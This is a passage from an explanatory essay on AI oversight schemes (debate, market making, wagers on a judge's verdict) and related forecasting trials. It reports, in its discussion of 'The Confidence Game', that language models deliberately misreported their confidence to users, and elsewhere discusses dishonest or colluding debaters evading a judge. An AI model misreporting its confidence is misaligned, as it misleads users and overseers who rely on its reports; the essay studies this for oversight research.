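The protocol multiplies the payments by ρ in each successive round, so that what an honest Alice earns by catching a small error late outweighs what she lost earlier. The main theorem has two halves, for an argument d levels deep:

- **Completeness.** If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim that comes up and has a stable argument, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
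- **Soundness.** Against any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

An Alice who is right 90% of the time can therefore earn at most about 90% of what an honest Alice can, so training should push her toward the truth. The drawback is that some true arguments fail. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and leave the fuzzier ones to debate.

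The bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims Alice uses per round, so it is modest compared with Alice's effort only if q is small. The factor is about 260,000 for six subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

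Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it in the July 2026 version. The original definition of stability limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, which is its probability given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its probability taken alone. In the ten-step case, Bob's dishonest story changes each marginal probability by only 0.1, but it makes any one subclaim certainly false given that the other nine are true. The original definition excluded stories that cause such large conditional changes, even though they can defeat a true argument.

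#### How close this is to a wager

In both schemes, one party sets odds on subclaims, another profits by finding bad odds, and the human examines very little. But in debate, Bob has to set odds on every claim, and he and Alice never bargain to reach market-clearing odds. The protocol fixes the stakes, and nobody pays for the judge's time. A debate always ends in a human judgment, even if the two sides agree. Its guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, which is useful for training AI systems but less useful to Judy, who wants an answer to a single question about the minimum wage.

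Christiano could still borrow a method from Brown-Cohen and colleagues to settle bets on subclaims that Judy never rules on. They settle their bets against the prices one level down, and a similar method might work for his wagers, as long as the chain of bets sometimes ends in a real verdict.

### Predicting where the judge will end up

The proposal closest to the wager scheme may be Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model shows the person whatever argument would move them furthest from that prediction. The predictor then updates, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. Developers then keep only the predictor. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version of this for language models.

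Hubinger got the idea by imagining a trader who can influence the event that a market is pricing. Suppose a contract that pays 1 if Judy eventually agrees costs 0.60, and the trader knows an argument that would raise the chance that she agrees to 0.80. He can buy the contract, show her the argument and make 0.20 on average. If the price stays at 0.60 when such traders are free to act, it should already reflect every argument they could make.

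The arguer must care only about its current move, because otherwise it could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger notes that this is why Christiano had rejected Katja Grace's earlier scheme for buying the truth from a liar.

#### Whether the judge can trust the predictions

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making is weaker than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers together. Debaters can find their disagreement in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the list. In market making, the human has to reach the right answer from the arguments she sees, and she has no reason to believe the arguer's figure for half the list, so she would need about a thousand steps. In the terms of the 2018 theorem, debate reaches PSPACE, while market making reaches only NP.

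Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers. The arguer says the predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second, and the human checks only that x + y is the proposed total. The predictor must be right about lists of one number, because the human can check those. If it is right about short lists, it must also be right about lists twice as long, since otherwise the arguer could exploit the mistake. In a follow-up post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), he offers proofs that forms of market making and amplification reach a larger complexity class than any earlier proposal was known to reach. For market making, he had put this class at R, which contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve at all.

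Judy does much the same when she relies on the odds for subclaims she hasn't examined, so the objections to Hubinger's reply matter for her too. The commenter's main worry was circular support. A predictor that wrongly believes 2 + 5 = 8 can cite this as proof that 8 − 5 = 2, and then cite the second equation as proof of the first. Each step looks valid, and the predictions are stable. In real cases, the equations would be too long for the human to check directly. Amplification has the same problem if an assistant passes a question along and it comes back in its original form.

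Hubinger's argument works for sums because every list breaks into shorter lists. He thought a human could in theory always insist on smaller subproblems, but the commenter doubted that a human could do so in practice. Disputes like the one over the minimum wage seem to support that doubt. Alice might defend a study by saying it fits her economic theory, and defend the theory by citing similar studies. It isn't obvious which is the smaller claim, and Christiano's scheme doesn't require arguments to form a tree.

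Another commenter suggested fixing debate by making debaters give up some of their score each time they go into the support for a claim. By default, the judge trusts a claim only if both sides accept it. An honest debater can bear the loss because her argument eventually reaches something the judge can check, while a debater whose support is circular keeps losing score without reaching such a point. A later version of the debate rules included this kind of penalty.

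Christiano's disputants already pay for each hearing, so Alice should keep losing points on a circular argument as long as Bob keeps contesting it. But if both expect Judy to find the argument convincing, the betting odds settle in Alice's favor and nobody pays anything.

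## What trials of predicting a judge's verdict have found

Most of the evidence on whether anyone can forecast a judge's conclusions comes from people who work on prediction markets. Well before Christiano's essay, some of them proposed paying forecasters based on someone's later opinion.

### Bets that a later judge settles

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) proposed betting markets on scientific controversies. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed for decades. Wegener could have opened a market on his theory, with a panel of geologists to judge it a century later, and bet a token sum at odds that implied a 20% chance of vindication. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to accept that figure or bet against it. Hanson writes that people who debate are in effect saying "I'll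 bet if we talked it out, you'd see I'm right", which is very nearly Christiano's wager.

Hanson's judges are paid for their time out of the stakes. Anyone who still holds a bet on the judging date loses a percentage, so most people should sell before then. Christiano's disputants have a similar reason to settle, but his judge's fee comes from the arbitrage gap, so only people who disagree pay it.

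Hanson suggests an "audit lottery" for disputes whose stakes are too small to pay a judge. Suppose a market holds $10, its rules allow 10% for judging, and the judge wants $5. The market gambles the $10 on a one in five chance of $50. If it wins, 10% of the $50 pays the judge, and the winning bets are worth about five times as much as before. If it loses, every bet becomes worthless and no one judges the dispute. On average, the judge hears one such dispute in five, and the bettors do as well as if they had paid her $1 each time. Christiano could use the same lottery for subclaims too minor to justify a hearing.

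Hanson also wanted judges to be paid partly in bets that a later, better-funded panel would uphold their verdict. A judge who skimmed the arguments would then tend to lose money. This might help with the careless judge in the court models, but it would require a second judge to review Judy's verdicts.

According to *gambling can save science* (2015), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Hanson's paper inspired economists in Stockholm to set up markets for betting on which psychology studies would fail to replicate. New experiments settled those bets, so the markets are weak evidence about forecasting a person's opinion.

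In 2018 Hanson applied the idea to the prestige of research. *How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes that a lottery select some papers for historians to evaluate about 30 years later. Several teams, unaware of each other, would rank each paper against others of its time, and the median would become its official rank. Traders would bet today on the rank a paper will receive, and the bets would pay out only if the lottery picked that paper. A later generation of historians might re-evaluate the first one's work, which again gives the judges a reason to be careful. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* suggests evaluating perhaps 1% of researchers in the distant future. The long wait makes the judging affordable, since a dollar that earns 7% a year becomes a million dollars in 204 years.

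The law professor Michael Abramowicz applied similar reasoning to government. *Information Markets, Administrative Decisionmaking, and Predictive Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Abramowicz, 2004) proposed a market that forecasts a cost-benefit analysis an official will carry out years after the policy decision. Nobody knows in advance who the official will be, so the price reflects what an average official would conclude.

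His later "normative markets", which he describes in the posts collected as *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* (2008), work as follows:

1. Traders forecast what a person would decide after hearing detailed arguments.
2. The group acts on the forecast straight away.
3. A random draw selects about one decision in ten for an actual hearing. Traders get their money back on the rest.
4. A second draw picks someone to hold the hearing, and their verdict determines the payouts.

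This arrangement would protect Judy from some of her own prejudices. If half the possible judges favor a higher minimum wage and half oppose it, their leanings roughly cancel in the price, but any bias they all share remains. Hanson raised a similar objection, that traders who forecast that people will later disapprove of a policy might merely be anticipating the evaluators' mistakes.

Abramowicz also noticed that a trader can write a persuasive argument for a decision, bet on that decision and then release the argument. He saw this as a way to get useful research done. Hubinger imagined the same trader twelve years later when he proposed market making.

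### Random checks or hearings on demand

Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting software, worked out a smaller version in 2018. In his example, Samantha is very good at scoring research papers from 1 to 10, but there are far more papers than she can score. Other people spend a month predicting her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten of them, chosen at random. The forecasters don't know which ten she will review, so they have a reason to be accurate about all 100. If Samantha used to spend 4 hours on each of 100 papers, she can now spend 40 hours on each of the ten in the same total time.

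Gooen also considered letting the judge pick the forecasts that look most questionable, which is closer to Christiano's rule. He thought this could be more efficient, but worried that forecasters would concentrate on the items they expected her to pick.

Random checks protect against collusion better than Christiano's rule, under which Judy never hears the claims that the two timber merchants agree to inflate. If she instead checks one claim in ten at random and they inflate 20, she has an 88% chance of checking at least one of the 20. But she must be able to find the truth on her own, since neither expert will help her.

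But random checks are very bad at finding a single well-hidden error. If one subclaim in a thousand is false, Judy has a 10% chance of finding it in a hundred hearings, while an honest opponent who knows where it is can show it to her in one. She probably needs both methods, and should spend most of her time on disputes and some on random checks of claims that nobody contests.

Random checks also make luck matter more, because if the judge settles only one bet in ten, each settled bet has to be for ten times as many points. When all of 100 even bets are settled at 10 points each, the typical swing is about 100 points. If Judy settles a random tenth of them at 100 points each, the typical swing is about 316 points, so everyone needs a pool about three times as large.

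### Ten claims about the Industrial Revolution

Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues tried random checking with real people and published the results in December 2019. They explain why it might matter in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Of the work covered here, this trial comes closest to testing whether people can predict a judge's considered opinion.

The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favorable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down a prior, a probability distribution over where her opinion would end up.

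Nineteen forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. The organizers recruited them mainly from the effective altruism and rationality communities, and paid them according to how far they beat the group's average forecast. A random number generator picked eight of the ten claims, and Van Nostrand had six hours to research them. Before she started, she read the forecasters' comments with their probabilities and opinions removed. She saw the rest after reaching her conclusions, and didn't change any of them.

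The trial used a logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability a forecast gave to the eventual answer. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse. The forecasters' combined predictions averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for giving the eventual answer a 70% probability. Van Nostrand's own priors scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%. The organizers later repeated the exercise with paid workers from an online platform, who also scored about −4.

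This result is encouraging, but the priors were easy to improve on. Someone who spends three minutes on a question and draws too narrow a distribution will get a terrible score even if she is roughly right. The organizers suspected that much of the improvement came from spreading the probability more widely, which requires no knowledge of history or of Van Nostrand. They noted that mixing in a flat distribution would have improved the forecasts further.

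The online workers are also a weak comparison group, because they didn't know who would judge the claims and they put in less effort. The 95% confidence bands for the two groups overlapped for most of the trial.

#### What the forecasts cost

Asking the 19 forecasters cost about 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organizers' time. The forecasters provided 72% or 73% as much value per unit of cost as she did. Multiplying the two figures gives a value ratio of about 87%, so the forecasts supplied most of the information that her own research would have added to her priors. The online workers had a negative value ratio because their average answers were further from her conclusions than her priors were.

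At these prices the method can't save money, however rarely the judge does any research, because the forecasts alone cost more than she does. It can only save her time, which may be enough when the forecasters are machines.

The method could also become much cheaper with human forecasters, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. If all 19 forecasters cost the same, using two of them would cost about 13% as much as asking Van Nostrand. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the first person to predict was usually one of the best forecasters.

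#### How much it says about wagers

The trial tested one part of the wager scheme, using forecasts in place of a judge's research. Nobody took the opposing side of a bet or split a claim into subclaims, and no disagreement triggered a hearing. The payments discouraged cooperation, since a forecaster who shared a good source improved the average he had to beat. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would read them.

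Those comments complicate the result, because a forecaster who bases his prediction on a source and then shows it to the judge will tend to agree with the judge even if the source is wrong. The organizers suggested repeating the trial on questions with known answers and hiding the comments from the judge. In Christiano's scheme, however, disputants are supposed to influence the judge with their arguments, and their opponents can object.

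A commenter asked what the forecasts add to the ordinary approach of hiring ten people to research ten questions each and paying them for good work. An employer can reward an employee who tells her she is biased, whereas a forecaster earns more by predicting the bias. A forecaster also earns nothing from true information that the judge wouldn't find or believe. Gooen replied that forecasters can see and learn from the current average, and that a standard procedure is easier to measure and improve.

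In two earlier trials with Van Nostrand, each with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, the forecasts predicted her conclusions poorly. That makes one success in three trials, and the successful trial had one judge and eight judged claims. These results show that forecasting a researcher's conclusions is possible, but they don't establish how far Judy should trust a 90% forecast from Alice and Bob.

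### Two copies of one model

The 2025 experiment in *From Competition to Coordination* replaced the people with language models. One copy of a model acts as market maker and gives an answer, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy, the trader, writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then answers again, given the argument. This repeats until the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other or the market maker has answered ten times.

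The experiment covered 16 models and five sets of questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
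| Moral intuitions (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied a lot around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The medium-sized Qwen models gained most, and the 8B model gained 11 to 18 points on every set. Two of the five GPT models got worse on four of the five sets. The Llama gain on misconceptions came almost entirely from the largest model, while the other three gained about one point on average.

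It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the market, because the baseline is the model's first attempt, and a model given several more attempts may correct itself without a trader. Market making was also up to 8 points more accurate than AI debate. That comparison is fairer, but it still isn't with the same model thinking for longer.

The larger problem for the wager scheme is that the experiment had no judge whose verdict could be predicted. The market maker estimated the answer itself, and no person read the arguments. The models had nothing at stake, and the experiment assumed that both acted in good faith. It therefore offers some evidence that adversarial arguments can improve a model's answers, but almost none that prices can stand in for a human's verdict.

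### Debaters who both expect to win

Machines that bet on a judge's verdict need to estimate their chances of winning reasonably well. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on public policy between pairs drawn from ten language models. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech the debater privately stated its chance of winning as a bet between 0 and 100. Since only one side can win, the two bets should add up to about 100.

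The two sides' bets averaged 73 after the opening speeches and 83 at the end. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides' final bets were above 75. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, where the sensible bet is 50. The last two columns of the table below apply the arbitrage formula to the average bets.

| Opponent | Opening bet | Closing bet | Arbitrage gap at the close | Stake that pays for a 30-minute hearing |
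|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 | 0.67 | 45 |
| A copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 0.50 | 60 |
| A copy, with both bets visible | 63.5 | 74.2 | 0.48 | 62 |
| A copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0.14 | 212 |

With debaters like these, Judy would find a profitable gap in almost every dispute, at very low stakes. If she gives two copies of a model 100 points each, their points will run out after at most six half-hour hearings. That limits the time she loses to a little over three hours, but she would spend it on whichever disputes came up first. Some gaps would arise because one side knew something important and others from bluster, and she couldn't tell which from the bets.

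The models became more confident at nearly the same rate whether they saw the opponent's bet or the bets were private, whereas the rational bettors of Geanakoplos and Sebenius would back down after seeing it. The warning about the 50% chance helped far more than showing them the opponent's bet, so the instructions Judy gives her disputants may matter a good deal.

The bets were hypothetical, though, so no model lost anything by being wrong, and nobody raised the stakes until one side backed down. People aren't obviously better, either. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 paper by Meer and Van Wesep in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Two opponents who each gave that estimate would leave a gap of 0.30.

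#### Whether losing teaches them

The models in those debates are now old, and the evidence up to late 2025 was mixed on whether newer ones do better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a record of their own successes and failures at a task. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, improved substantially. More capable models weren't consistently better. Even a small improvement might save Judy many hearings, because the models were risk-averse and took far fewer gambles once their confidence dropped a little.

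Arguing doesn't seem to make a model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models debated whether evidence supported a statement. Their confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60 to 70% confidence. The paper measured confidence in an answer, which isn't quite the same as confidence in persuading a judge. But Judy would do better to ignore Alice's odds if they came from a model like these.

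Some of the exaggeration may be deliberate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested models that had been told their true chance of being right on each task, so ignorance could not explain any misreporting. Each model then reported a confidence level to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task to it for a fee. The models misreported their confidence in every situation tested, mostly in the same direction. Wagers should discourage this, but only if the bets settle often enough.

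In the same experiment, the models also misjudged how the user would respond, which was less expected. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, they put the chance that she would at only 68% on average, even though they accurately estimated their own chance of being right. The wager scheme requires disputants to make this kind of prediction about the judge.

Models' calibration can be improved to some extent. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that in most settings, models corrected each other's mistakes more often when they stated their confidence. One method of rescaling the confidence scores backfired because it lowered the better model's confidence so much that the weaker model looked more certain even when it was wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward models for giving high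 confidence to correct answers and low confidence to incorrect ones.

For wagers, the reward would have to come from the judge's actual verdicts, since a debater can be right and still fail to persuade her. Those verdicts are slow to collect. The Van Nostrand trial produced eight in six hours.
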